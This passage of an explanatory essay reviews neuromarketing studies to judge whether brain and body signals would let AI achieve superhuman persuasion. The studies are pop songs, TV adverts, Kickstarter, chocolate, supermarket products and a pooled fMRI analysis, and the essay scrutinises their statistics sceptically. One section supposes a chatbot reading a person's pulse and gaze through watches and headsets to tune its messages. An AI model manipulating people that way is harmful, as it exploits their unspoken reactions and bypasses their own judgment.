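# What neuromarketing's track record suggests about limits on superhuman persuasion

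## What is neuromarketing, and why does it bear on AI persuasion?

Neuromarketing is the use of brain and body measurements to study and predict how people respond to products and messages. Researchers typically show volunteers an advertisement while a scanner, a cap of electrodes or a skin sensor records their reactions. They then check whether the recordings match what people remember, choose or buy. In *How to Conduct Valuable Marketing Research With Neurophysiological Tools*, Bigne, Boksem and colleagues (2025) reserve "neuromarketing" for commercial work and call the research behind it "consumer neuroscience", though they note that many people use the terms interchangeably.

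Some fears about AI persuasion assume that signals from the brain and body reveal what influences people better than their own words do. Neuromarketers have been testing this idea for more than twenty years. Companies with a strong financial motive have tried to use these signals to increase sales, and academics have checked some of the results against real markets.

### The claim and the "buy button"

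Market researchers usually ask people what they want, through surveys and focus groups. These methods are cheap and quick, but they depend on consumers' "willingness and competency" to describe how they feel, as Morin wrote in *Neuromarketing* (2011). A viewer who was amused by a vulgar advert might not admit it, and even a viewer who answers honestly might be wrong about how he feels.

Ale Smidts, a professor of marketing research in Rotterdam, gave an example of honest error in his inaugural lecture, *Kijken in het brein* ("Looking into the brain", 2002). People choosing a car on a website paid more attention to safety when the page had a red background and more to price when it was green, without realising it. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) point out two problems of timing in *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*: people rate their feelings only after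 an advert has ended, and they cannot perfectly foresee what they will buy.

The field's founders concluded from this that measuring the brain or body directly should predict behaviour better than self-report, meaning what people say when asked. That doesn't follow on its own, because a survey answer can be flawed and still predict behaviour better than a skin sensor. The answer may also already contain most of the information the sensor picks up. For example, someone whose palms sweat during a horror trailer can usually say that it was frightening.

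Marketers were measuring physical responses long before the word "neuromarketing" appeared in 2002. They tracked pupil size in the 1970s, and in the 1980s a group at the University of Wisconsin recorded brain waves during television commercials. Levallois, Smidts and Wouters (2019), in *The emergence of neuromarketing investigated through online public communications (2002–2008)*, traced the word's first appearance in English to a June 2002 press release from the BrightHouse Institute for Thought Sciences, a company in Atlanta. Smidts used the word independently in a lecture that October, where he warned that the techniques needed much more basic research before anyone could apply them.

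According to press reports that Levallois and colleagues collected, BrightHouse rented scanners from Emory University's medical facilities for $550 to $1,000 an hour and charged clients $50,000 to $250,000 for a study of 12 to 30 people. In September 2003 *Forbes* ran a cover story on the new industry, "In Search of the Buy Button". Two months later the consumer group Commercial Alert demanded that Emory stop the work. Emory's magazine *Momentum* (2005) quoted the group's charge that scientists there were finding "new ways to subjugate the mind and manipulate it for commercial gain".

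The salesmen who promised a buy button and the critics who feared one both assumed that the method worked. A few people doubted this at the time. The Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, a campaign group that also worried about mental privacy, judged in 2004 that neuromarketing's hype was "much larger than its actual power to steer consumer behavior". *Nature Neuroscience* ran an editorial that year titled "Brain scam?" The early showpieces did little to answer these doubts. In 2006 a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, scanned five people watching Super Bowl adverts and announced which adverts had succeeded, but Roger Dooley, a blogger friendly to the field, found that market data contradicted the ranking. The branding consultant Martin Lindstrom then published *Buyology* (2008), a bestseller based on a $7 million study of 2,000 volunteers. Research Live (2009), a trade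 publication, wrote that "needless to say" the buy button had not been found.

The industry still grew, and Levallois and colleagues counted 13 neuromarketing firms in 2008, more than 80 in 2012 and more than 100 in 2016. Smidts, Hsu and colleagues observed in *Advancing consumer neuroscience* (2014) that many firms relied on eye tracking, skin sensors and facial coding, and that only a few used fMRI. So a good fMRI result in a journal was not evidence that the services most clients bought worked.

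Buyers had little means of telling good vendors from bad, so the Advertising Research Foundation, an American body of advertisers, media companies, agencies and universities, began evaluating neuromarketing methods. In its first project, reported in 2011, a panel of scientific experts reviewed eight vendors. The project included only vendors that agreed to disclose their procedures, and reviewing those procedures could not show whether the vendors' forecasts were accurate. For the follow-up project, Neuro 2.0, six corporate sponsors supplied adverts and sales data, which Venkatraman and colleagues used to compare six methods against actual market responses.

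### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by tracking blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses oxygen, and the body responds by sending more oxygen-rich blood. The scanner can detect this change because haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen. The signal lags brain activity by seconds but locates it to within millimetres, even deep in the brain. Marketing researchers pay particular attention to the ventral striatum, a deep region whose activity rises when a person expects a reward. They read a strong response there as a sign that the viewer wants the product.

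Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It times changes to within milliseconds but locates them only to within centimetres, and it detects activity in deep structures such as the ventral striatum poorly. One common measure is the strength of alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second), which weaken where the cortex is busy, so a drop in alpha at the back of the head suggests that the viewer is attending to the picture. Another measure, frontal asymmetry, compares alpha on the left and right sides of the forehead. Some researchers take relatively greater cortical activity on the left as a sign of positive emotion, while others take it only as a sign of an urge to approach something, whether or not the feeling is pleasant.

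Researchers measure skin conductance by applying a voltage too weak to feel between electrodes on the fingers or palm. The skin conducts better when the sweat glands become active, usually one to five seconds after the event that triggers them. The reading indicates arousal, or how strong a reaction is, but does not reliably show whether the reaction is delight or disgust.

Heart rate is harder to interpret because one branch of the nervous system speeds it up and another slows it down. Researchers take a faster pulse as a sign of arousal and a slower one as a sign of attention, so an advert that both excites and absorbs its viewers may leave their average pulse about the same.

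Eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and use the reflections to work out where a person is looking, 60 to 120 times a second. People see sharply in only about two degrees of their visual field and have to move their eyes to take in the rest, so gaze is good evidence of visual attention. Gaze needs the least interpretation of all these measures, though people also stare at things they dislike. Many trackers also record pupil size, another sign of arousal.

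Facial coding software classifies the movements of a filmed face into emotions such as happiness, anger or disgust. It needs only a camera, but Bigne and colleagues note that people may feel something while watching an advert with a blank face. Electrodes over the muscles used to smile and frown can detect movements too slight to see, but they have to be attached to the viewer's face.

The implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words and brand names on a computer, without recording brain or body activity. If someone responds faster when a brand shares a response key with pleasant words than when it shares one with unpleasant words, researchers infer a favourable association that the person may not have stated.

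In nearly all these cases the recording is reliable, but the interpretation is less so. Neuroscientists warn against "reverse inference", or reasoning backwards from activity in a brain region to a particular mental state. Expecting a reward raises activity in the ventral striatum, but other things may raise it too. This is a serious problem for explaining a purchase but matters less for predicting one, since a signal that reliably precedes purchases is useful even if nobody knows what it means.

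### How to judge a prediction

Suppose a chocolate company makes 30 adverts and shows them to 40 volunteers. The volunteers rate how much they like each advert and how likely they are to buy the bar it advertises, while sensors record their skin conductance. Afterwards, each volunteer picks one bar to keep. The company then airs the adverts and records how much each raises sales.

Individual prediction means working out which chocolate bar a given volunteer will pick, while aggregate prediction means working out which adverts will sell chocolate to the many people who never visited the laboratory. Researchers call aggregate prediction neuroforecasting when it relies on the brain activity of a small group. Averaging over 40 people cancels much of the noise in individual recordings, so the averages might forecast sales tolerably well even if no single volunteer's readings were of any use. That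 would be enough for a company planning a national campaign, but a machine trying to persuade one particular person would need useful readings from that person.

To score its sales forecast the company can compute R-squared, the share of the variation in sales between adverts that its model explains, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Say the two ratings together give an R-squared of 0.40. The trouble with this number is that it never falls when an analyst adds another predictor. With only 30 adverts, almost any column of figures will match sales a little by luck. Adjusted R-squared corrects for the number of predictors. With *n* adverts and *p* predictors, it is

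adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *p* − 1),

which brings the 0.40 down to 0.36. If the company now adds skin conductance and R-squared climbs to 0.50, the adjusted figure rises to 0.44, a real improvement. If it has to add five different body measures to reach the same 0.50, the adjusted figure drops to 0.34, and the apparent gain was probably luck.

The rise from 0.36 to 0.44 is the incremental validity of skin conductance, meaning how much it improves a forecast that already includes cheaper measures, above all self-report. An EEG experiment that Smidts described in his lecture illustrates how a measure can predict well on its own and still have no incremental validity. Thirty-five women watched television commercials and, a week later, tried to recognise scenes from them. They recognised 66% of the scenes that had produced a fast response in the left half of the brain, against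 38% of those that had produced a slow one. They also recognised 63% of the scenes that lasted longer than a second and a half, against 41% of the shorter ones. Scene length predicted recognition nearly as well as the 64-electrode EEG did, so the EEG has incremental validity only if it still separates remembered from forgotten scenes of the same length.

Even adjusted R-squared can overstate how well a model predicts, because the formula counts only the predictors the analyst kept, not those the analyst tried and dropped. With a brain scan, an analyst can try thousands of locations and moments as predictors. An out-of-sample test addresses this problem by checking the model's predictions on data that played no part in fitting it. The chocolate company could use 20 adverts to choose its predictors and fit its model, then forecast sales for the other 10. If the model only captured chance patterns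 in the first 20, its forecasts for the others will be poor.

### The forecast about AI

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Superhuman persuasion here means being clearly better than the best human persuaders at changing beliefs or behaviour.

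Two years later, Altman described a subtler danger to the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He said that if the whole world talks to one model, the model might convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

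Neither of Altman's warnings depends on sensors, but a stronger version of the forecast adds them. IEEE Brain's *Marketing Application Preamble* (2024) notes that smartwatches already monitor heart rate and skin temperature, that virtual reality headsets come with eye and face tracking, and that EEG devices are becoming smaller and cheaper. A chatbot limited to text has to judge its effect on people from what they type. With access to a watch and a headset, it could also detect a faster pulse or a longer gaze and adjust its next sentence. This would get around both of the obstacles that Morin described, because people would not have to be willing or able to report their feelings. IEEE Brain also notes that brain recordings seem to promise validity because they come directly from the consumer, but that the methods are still under development.

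For such data to make a persuader more powerful, four things have to be true:

1. The signal carries information about what the person will believe or do.
2. The information is new, in the sense that the persuader could not have got it more cheaply from the person's words, clicks or past purchases.
3. The information improves the choice of message. If the same message works best on everyone, knowing more about the listener changes nothing.
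4. The better message changes behaviour, by more than the message that the persuader would otherwise have sent.

If any step in this chain fails, the persuader gains nothing, and modest losses at each step can leave very little gain at the end. Neuromarketing research has mostly tested whether the signal carries information and whether that information is new. Testing whether the information leads to better messages, and whether those messages change what people do, requires experiments that send different messages to different people. These include recent tests of AI persuaders with and without personal data.

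Getting new information from such measurements is also harder for an AI system than it was for the chocolate company. Neuromarketers usually had to improve on a short questionnaire, but a chatbot may have months of conversation with the same person, so a pulse reading has to add something those conversations don't already reveal.

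## Do brain scans predict sales better than surveys do?

fMRI is the neuromarketing instrument most likely to detect something people cannot report, because it can measure activity in the ventral striatum and the others mostly can't. Since 2011, several teams have each scanned a few dozen volunteers, asked those volunteers or a larger group for their opinions, and compared both with what the public bought. The scans have usually predicted sales better than the opinions did, but how much that means depends on which opinions were used for the comparison.

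### Pop songs

Gregory Berns and Sara Moore of Emory University ran the first test in 2006. They scanned the brains of 32 adolescents while playing them 15-second clips of songs that little-known artists had posted on MySpace, a social network. The adolescents also rated how much they liked each song. According to Scientific American's *Brain Scans Predict Pop Hits*, the researchers then waited about three years to see how the songs did, and a tiny percentage became very popular.

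The analysis covered 27 of the adolescents and the 87 of 120 songs that had sales data. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, tended to be higher for songs that later sold well. Averaged across listeners, this activity accounted for about 10% of the variation in sales, according to *Can Brain Scans Predict Music Sales?* (2011). The adolescents' own ratings did not correlate significantly with sales.

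Ten per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. A record label that signed the bands with the strongest striatal response would do better than one that chose at random, but most of its signings would still flop. The sales figures also didn't match the experiment well. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* pointed out that the adolescents heard single songs, while the figures included albums and compilations, so a forgettable song on a popular compilation could count as a hit. Antonio Rangel, a neuroeconomist at Caltech, said "I would not invest in a company based on this," but thought that scanning might be useful alongside surveys and focus groups.

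The ratings were also a weak benchmark. A label could learn far more by questioning a thousand music buyers than by asking 27 teenagers how much they like a 15-second clip. *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products with fMRI* (Varga, Tusche and colleagues, 2021) notes that most later studies have the same weakness, because they compare brain activity only with other data from the same few people in the laboratory. The exception it names is the study of television adverts by Venkatraman's team.

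### Television adverts

Venkatraman and colleagues tested self-report much more fairly. They showed 37 thirty-second adverts for 15 brands to 277 people in separate groups. The largest group, 186 people, answered ten questions after each advert and later took a surprise test of which scenes they recognised. Eighty of those 186 also took an implicit association test. Another 29 people watched with an eye tracker and with sensors for heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, and 29 more wore EEG caps. The team scanned the brains of the remaining 33 and excluded the data from four who had moved too much.

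The outcome was each advert's elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. If an advert has an elasticity of 0.1, airing it 10% more should raise sales by about 1%. The team could obtain elasticities for only 26 of the 37 adverts. It estimated 21 of them from records of sales and airtime, allowing for influences such as price and season. A financial services company supplied the other five without disclosing how it had estimated them. Only ten of the team's 21 estimates differed from zero at the conventional 5% level. Four were negative, which would mean the adverts reduced sales, and the team replaced these with zero.

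So the target itself was noisy. That noise makes every predictor look weaker than it is, but it also gives a flexible model more random variation to fit.

Elasticities differed between companies for reasons unrelated to how people reacted to the adverts, so every model included a separate term for each company. Those terms alone gave an adjusted R-squared of about 0.31. Adding the self-report measures (liking, familiarity, recognition and the change in people's intention to buy) raised it by 72%, to about 0.54. No other method raised it nearly as much on its own.

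The survey may have done better partly because 186 people answered it, while only 29 wore each set of sensors. Sample size probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because the smaller groups answered some of the same questions and their average answers closely matched the large group's.

The team had too few adverts to put all six methods into one model, so it added the other five to the self-report model one at a time.

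| Measures in the model | Adjusted R² | Probability of the result if the added measures were useless |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report alone | about 0.54 | |
| Self-report and fMRI | 0.856 | 0.011 |
| Self-report and implicit tests | 0.580 | 0.471 |
| Self-report and EEG | 0.521 | 0.399 |
| Self-report and eye tracking | 0.498 | 0.389 |
| Self-report, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance | 0.378 | 0.949 |

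Venkatraman and colleagues write that only fMRI raised adjusted R-squared, but in their results the implicit tests also raised it, by 8%. A gain of that size could easily be due to chance. EEG, eye tracking and the body measures all lowered adjusted R-squared.

EEG and eye tracking predicted elasticities moderately well when the team left self-report out. The team thinks these instruments probably pick up much of what people can already say in a questionnaire. Some of the body measures also overlapped with the questionnaire. Adverts that slowed the pulse more, for example, tended to be better liked and to raise people's intention to buy. The team averaged every signal over the full 30 seconds of an advert, which may have hidden brief reactions and made the cheaper sensors look less useful than they are.

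The ventral striatum was the only one of four brain regions with a clear effect on the forecast. Across the adverts, its activity had almost no correlation with how much people liked the adverts (−0.03) and very little with the change in their intention to buy (0.14). A persuader would want a signal like this, which tracks sales and which a questionnaire doesn't capture.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because the fMRI model fits 19 coefficients to only 26 adverts. The coefficients are a constant, five company terms, one each for liking, familiarity and recognition, six for purchase intent (whose effect the team allowed to differ between companies), and four for brain regions.

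With 26 adverts, converting adjusted R-squared back to ordinary R-squared gives 0.96 for the model with 18 predictors besides the constant, and 0.80 for the self-report model, which has 14. Eighteen predictors made of random numbers would give an ordinary R-squared of 0.72 on average. The adjustment corrects for this inflation on average, but with only seven more adverts than coefficients, the adjusted figure is very imprecise, and two or three unusual adverts could change it a lot.

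Some of the coefficients are hard to believe. Adverts that raised people's intention to buy had higher elasticities at one consumer products company (a coefficient of 8.29) but lower ones at another (−1.79). Adverts that more people recognised also had lower elasticities. The model could not forecast the elasticity of an advert from a company outside the study, because it would have no company term or purchase-intent coefficient for that company. The team held no adverts back for an out-of-sample test.

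The study also made five comparisons, one for each added method, which made a chance result more likely. The standard correction multiplies each p-value by five, which raises the fMRI result from 0.011 to 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, as Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge. The result is more credible because they chose their four brain regions in advance, and the one that worked, the ventral striatum, had also worked for Berns and Moore. The study is decent evidence that activity in this region carries information that survey answers miss, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

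### Documentaries, chocolate and restaurant dishes

An out-of-sample test is even more convincing when the outcome hasn't happened yet. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) took 36 documentary film projects recently posted on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects and a project fails if it misses its target. Thirty volunteers lay in a scanner and saw each project's picture for two seconds and its description for six, then decided whether to back it from a $5 stake. The team picked one decision at random and carried it out with real money, so the volunteers had a reason to choose honestly. Weeks later, 18 of the projects had reached their targets.

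The projects that volunteers backed, liked or expected to succeed did no better on Kickstarter than the others. A statistical model that used their choices and ratings classified 52.9% of the projects correctly as successes or failures, which is about chance. A model that used activity in five brain regions, chosen from earlier research, classified 59.1% correctly, and only the ventral striatum contributed significantly. Adding the choices and ratings to the brain data lowered accuracy to 56.5%. A model that used activity from the whole brain, tested each time on a project it had not been fitted to, reached 67%.

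The team then repeated the experiment with 32 new volunteers and 36 new projects. This time the model that used choices and ratings scored 55.8%, and the brain model scored 61.1%. The team suspects that people's first emotional reactions to a project vary less from person to person than their final decisions.

The same pattern appeared twice, which strengthens the evidence considerably, but the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. Genevsky and colleagues compared their score with 50%, which is too low a baseline unless they first balanced the successes and failures. They describe doing this for the volunteers' individual choices but not for the Kickstarter outcomes.

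In the first experiment, the type of picture each project used also helped predict success, and it costs nothing to record. Each picture showed mainly a face, a place or some text, with 12 projects of each type. Ten of the 12 projects with faces reached their targets, compared with six of the 12 with text and two of the 12 with places. Anyone who knew this pattern could have sorted about 72% of the projects correctly without a scanner. But nobody knew it beforehand, and activity in the ventral striatum still predicted success after the team allowed for the type of picture.

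With 36 projects, we can at least estimate the role of luck, but luck is much harder to rule out with six adverts, the number Kühn, Strelow and Gallinat (2016) tested in *Multiple "buy buttons" in the brain*. They scanned 18 women looking at the adverts, which were all for Duplo, a German chocolate bar, and measured activity in eight brain regions. They had decided in advance that activity in six regions should count in an advert's favour and activity in the other two against it. A supermarket then displayed the bar with a different advert in each of six weeks.

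*Can brain activity predict chocolate sales?* (Gottwald, 2017) reports that 317 of more than 63,000 customers bought the bar, an average of about 53 per advert. The scan score correctly predicted the two best-selling adverts. The women's two favourites came last and third from last in sales, and one of these was a control advert that showed the bar next to a toothbrush.

Someone choosing two adverts at random would pick the two best sellers one time in 15. With about 53 sales per advert, chance could also have changed the order of adverts with similar sales. Gottwald raised further objections. The best-selling advert was the first to go on display, so customers may just have noticed something new in the shop. The researchers did not fully explain how they set the weights in their formula. They asked the women which advert they liked, when they should have asked how much each advert made them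 want the chocolate. The paper gave only Strelow's university affiliation, although he was head of shopper communication at Ferrero, which makes Duplo.

An earlier experiment tested even fewer items, just three anti-smoking campaigns. According to Varga and colleagues, researchers scanned 30 smokers who wanted to quit. Activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how many calls each campaign brought to a helpline more accurately than the smokers' own rankings did. But three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would have a one-in-six chance of being right.

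In *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023) studied 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's menu. They scanned 27 of the chain's customers, who had gone without food for three hours, and kept the data from the 22 who lay still enough. The customers looked at a photograph and description of each dish and said whether they would eat it, knowing that they would get a voucher for one of their choices. The chain then supplied a year of sales figures.

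Activity in the right ventral striatum had a correlation of 0.28 with sales, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation, close to the 10% for pop songs. The team tested three slightly different spots in the striatum. Two came from earlier research, and the team located the third by comparing customers' responses to dishes they liked and disliked. The 0.28 correlation came from the third spot, so the team needed self-report to know where in the brain to look. A model that combined the scans with price, portion weight, and the customers' choices and survey answers reached an R-squared of 0.33, but that figure doesn't show how much the scans contributed.

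Results from studies this small are bound to vary a lot, and a later analysis pools 16 datasets to find the average advantage.

### Supermarket products and the price of a scan

The most realistic commercial test used 56 food and drink products from a German supermarket chain with nearly 7,000 stores. For a new product to succeed, a store manager has to stock it and then customers have to buy it. In *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*, Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues (2026) tried to predict both decisions from the retailer's records of prices and promotions, a survey of 1,451 customers, and brain scans of 44 people who were deciding whether to buy the products with real money at stake.

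The survey predicted the managers' decisions much better than the scans did, and the scans added little to it. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don't)*, the most useful survey question asked customers whether other people would buy the product. The Kickstarter volunteers had answered a similar question about each project's chances, but their answers had no predictive value. The question may have worked better for store managers because they also guess what other people will buy, so customers' answers are likely to match the managers' guesses, whether or not those guesses are right.

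The scans improved the forecast of sales to customers by about 18% over the retailer's records alone. The advantage was clearest for products that customers rated as innovative. People could say fairly accurately whether they would buy familiar kinds of food, but their stated intentions were unreliable for products unlike anything they had bought before. This limits how useful a scan would be to a persuader, since much advertising is for things that people already know well.

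The team also found that survey answers from the 44 people in the laboratory predicted as well as those from the 1,451 customers, so a bigger survey would not have closed the gap in this study. That weakens the complaint that earlier studies put surveys at a disadvantage by asking too few people.

The 18% gain was calculated without the survey, so it doesn't show how much the scans add to what the survey already predicts. An earlier version of the study, by Varga and colleagues, makes that comparison. They fitted their models to 34 products that the chain had launched before November 2016 and tested them on 17 that it launched later. They measured error as the average gap between forecast and actual weekly sales, as a percentage of actual sales.

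| Data in the forecast | Error without scans | Error with scans |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales of older products | 84% | 60% |
| Survey | 81% | 85% |
| Prices and promotions | 69% | 55% |
| Prices, promotions and survey | 71% | 55% |
| Prices, promotions, survey and laboratory purchases | 61% | 51% |

Adding scans to the market data and the survey cut the error from 71% to 55%, a reduction of 23%. The survey made the forecast from prices and promotions slightly worse. The purchase decisions that the 44 volunteers made in the scanner were more useful, and a company could collect decisions like these without a scanner. The best forecast without scan data included these decisions, and adding scans cut its error from 61% to 51%, or by about a sixth.

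These gains held out of sample, which the television study did not show, but the forecasts still missed by half on average. The worst misses all came from one product that sold far better than the retailer's managers had expected. Scanning did not reveal this surprise hit, the product a company would most like to know about in advance.

The result also depends on which products are in the sample. When the team left the best-selling product out of the fitting, adding scans to all the other data lowered the error only from 65% to 63%. Combining scans with only prices and promotions gave an error of 56%, so the scans still had predictive value, but including the survey made the full model worse. The team also ran its survey and scans in the summer of 2018, after the sales it was trying to forecast. Only 5% of the people surveyed had bought the newer products before, so familiarity probably had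 little effect on the results. Still, the team was reconstructing a forecast, whereas the Kickstarter outcomes had not happened yet.

For songs and television adverts, more activity in the ventral striatum went with higher sales. But in the German data, products that produced more activity there when people first saw them sold less. The relationship turned positive only in the later part of each trial, when the price was on the screen. Activity in the insula, which had weakly predicted failure in the crowdfunding experiments, went with higher sales. A model fitted to this retailer's products can account for such reversals. But a company that had relied on the earlier studies and launched the products that produced the most activity in the striatum at first sight would have picked the wrong ones. Anyone who wants to use these signals for a new purpose would first need sales data from that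 purpose to learn whether more activity predicts higher or lower sales.

The financial return on brain scans depends on what data a company already has. INSEAD Knowledge estimates that a representative survey for 50 products costs about €15,000 and a comparable fMRI study about €30,000. It estimates that better forecasts would save the chain around €56,000 a year with scans alone and €225,000 with both, mainly by avoiding surplus stock and missed sales.

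The calculations in the earlier version can be used to estimate the value in euros of adding scans to the other data. Varga and colleagues assume that savings rise in proportion to the drop in error. On that assumption, cutting the error from 71% to 55% on the 17 test products is worth about €18,000 if managers take four weeks to correct their orders, and about €36,000 if they take eight. The quotes the team obtained for the fMRI study were €29,000 and €35,000. So on those products the scans would break even only if managers were slow to correct their orders, although a study of 50 products would spread the cost over more products.

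Even these savings seem overstated, because the calculation sets the cost of holding surplus stock at 20% of its value per week, and businesses usually quote a rate like that per year. If the 20% were a yearly rate, the extra accuracy from the scans would save the retailer a few hundred euros on the 17 products.

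## How large is the advantage when studies are pooled, and can it be trusted?

In *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025), Scholz, Chan and colleagues pooled 16 fMRI datasets covering 572 people, 739 messages and 21,688 trials, each of which recorded one person's response to one message. They call this a mega-analysis because they reprocessed the raw scans, whereas a meta-analysis combines published results. They found that brain activity provided some information about a message's success that the scanned volunteers' own answers did not. The effect was small, and the extra information seems to have come from a different part of the brain than earlier studies suggested.

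### What the pooled scans showed

The messages included television adverts, film trailers, crowdfunding projects, and campaigns about smoking and sunscreen. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication*, volunteers saw them in a scanner and then usually said how much they liked each one, or whether they intended to change their behaviour. The team used these answers to measure how effective the messages were in individuals, so at that level the scans were predicting self-report.

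The team measured effectiveness at scale by the response of larger groups who had never been in the scanner. For some messages it had records of behaviour, such as clicks on a web banner, donations to a campaign or views of a video, but for others it had only another group's survey answers. An average over both kinds of outcome can't show how well scans predict behaviour.

The team analysed the trials with linear mixed-effects models, a type of regression that allows for one person's responses tending to resemble each other. It focused on two brain systems that existing theories had singled out, the reward system and the mentalizing system. The reward system includes the ventral striatum. The mentalizing system, which is active when people think about what others think and feel, includes the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and the temporal poles (near the temples). More activity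 in either system went with greater effectiveness, both in the scanned volunteers and at scale.

A wider search of the brain also linked success to activity in language, emotion and sensorimotor regions. Activity in the emotion regions tracked how messages did with large audiences but not how the scanned volunteers rated them. Scholz's explanation, in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, is that basic emotional responses may be more universal than considered opinions. Genevsky's team explained its Kickstarter results in much the same way.

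The team then controlled for the volunteers' self-reports. Mentalizing activity still predicted success at scale, but reward activity seems to have added little. In an earlier analysis of the same collection, which Chan, Scholz and Falk presented at SNE (2024), a neuroeconomics conference, self-report mediated the effect of reward activity. Messages that activated the reward system did well with the public, but the volunteers also rated those messages highly, so their ratings already contained the information.

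This appears to conflict with the studies of adverts and crowdfunding, in which activity in the ventral striatum seemed to add predictive information to the volunteers' answers. Both results could be right, since a region might add to self-report for crowdfunding projects but not for health campaigns. But the pooled analysis weakens the case for treating the ventral striatum as a general-purpose detector of unspoken desire.

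### What the summary figure means

Scholz, Chan and Falk told Dolan that the brain activity they tracked had an effect size of roughly *d* = 0.22 at the population level. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If we sorted messages into successes and failures, the average brain response to the successes would be about a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

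Outcomes such as view counts don't come in two groups, however, and a mixed-effects model produces a slope. So the 0.22 must be a conversion from the models' results, and the three researchers present it as a rough translation. The usual formula for turning *d* back into a correlation is

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4),

which gives about 0.11. Squaring that gives 0.012, so the brain activity would explain about 1.2% of the variation in success. That looks tiny next to the 10% for pop songs and the 8% for restaurant dishes.

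The comparison is probably unfair to the pooled analysis. The figures for songs and dishes used brain activity averaged over more than 20 people, whereas the 0.22 seems to describe single trials, which are much noisier. Averaging made a large difference in *Neural signals predict information sharing across cultures* (Chan, Scholz and colleagues, 2023), an experiment led by some of the same researchers. The team scanned 94 young adults at a Dutch and an American university while they read summaries of *New York Times* articles. One reader's brain response to one article explained less than 1% of the variation in how often people shared it on Facebook. Averaged over the 31 or so people who read each article, the responses explained about 10%.

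The 0.22 also describes brain activity on its own, not its incremental validity, which for the reward system may be close to nothing.

A pooled average can hide large differences between types of message, and Scholz's team acknowledges that it cannot yet explain why the links are stronger in some contexts than in others. Across the pooled studies, for example, more activity in emotion regions was associated with greater success. But when researchers showed smokers real anti-smoking web banners, in *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, the banners that produced brain patterns resembling negative emotion got fewer clicks. Perhaps people would rather not click on something that frightens them. The relevant brain system may also change within a single genre. In *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*,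 the researchers needed both the reward and mentalizing circuits to account for two types of ISIS propaganda video. A persuader using the pooled result would still have to find out which signal mattered for a given message, and in which direction.

### How a result like this could be inflated

All 16 datasets came from the co-authors' own experiments. The co-authors include Genevsky, Smidts and Venkatraman, but not the researchers behind the pop-song, Duplo and German supermarket studies. The pool therefore probably contains some of the evidence described in the previous section, and is more useful as a summary of that evidence than as independent confirmation.

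Reprocessing raw data reduces selective reporting within a study, because a laboratory that published only the brain region with the best results would have to hand over the whole scan, and the pooled analysis would treat it like all the others. But whole experiments can still be missing. If a laboratory scanned 30 people and found nothing, its data may never have reached the pool. Collaborators can help by contributing unpublished data, but only if they kept it and remember to offer it.

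The pool also changed during the project. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Mega-analysis on Neural Predictors of Message Effectiveness and Behavior Change* described 17 studies, with more expected, but the published analysis has 16. Between the 2024 conference and publication, the number of messages fell from 768 to 739 and the number of trials by about 1,400. There are many innocent reasons to drop data, such as a corrupted scan or a missing sales figure. The changes were probably too small to affect the averages much.

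Small studies can also make the effect look larger than it is. The datasets average about 36 people and 46 messages each. With 46 messages, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the true correlation is 0.15. Most studies of this size will then find no significant correlation, and the significant results will be at least 0.29, about twice the true value. If journals prefer significant results, the published record will exaggerate the effect even when every team is honest. This publication bias is a good reason to expect the pooled effect to be smaller than the early single-study effects.

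Analysts of brain scans also have many choices to make, including how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the image, where a region begins and ends, and which statistical model to fit. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same fMRI data. No two teams chose identical procedures, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose intermediate brain maps were very similar. Researchers who bet on the outcome in prediction markets overestimated how many significant results the teams would find. Combining the teams' results did, however, produce a clear consensus about which regions were active. Scholz and colleagues put every dataset through one standard procedure, which removes differences in analysis between studies, but it is only one of many procedures they could have chosen.

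This freedom can matter a lot when there are few messages. In a made-up example, an analyst has sales figures for 20 adverts and measures activity in 100 brain regions, none of which is related to sales. By chance alone, about five of the regions will pass the 5% significance test. If the regions vary independently, the one with the strongest correlation with sales will typically have a correlation of about 0.58 and appear to explain a third of the variation, more than three times what the ventral striatum explained for pop songs. An analyst who reports only that region could publish the result, even though it contains no information about advertising. With 739 adverts, the strongest of the 100 regions would appear to explain only about 1% of the variation.

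The size of the pool makes the findings more trustworthy, as does the choice of the reward and mentalizing systems based on earlier theory. The results for language, emotion and sensorimotor regions came from an exploratory search and need a fresh test before anyone relies on them.

### Do the models work on new data?

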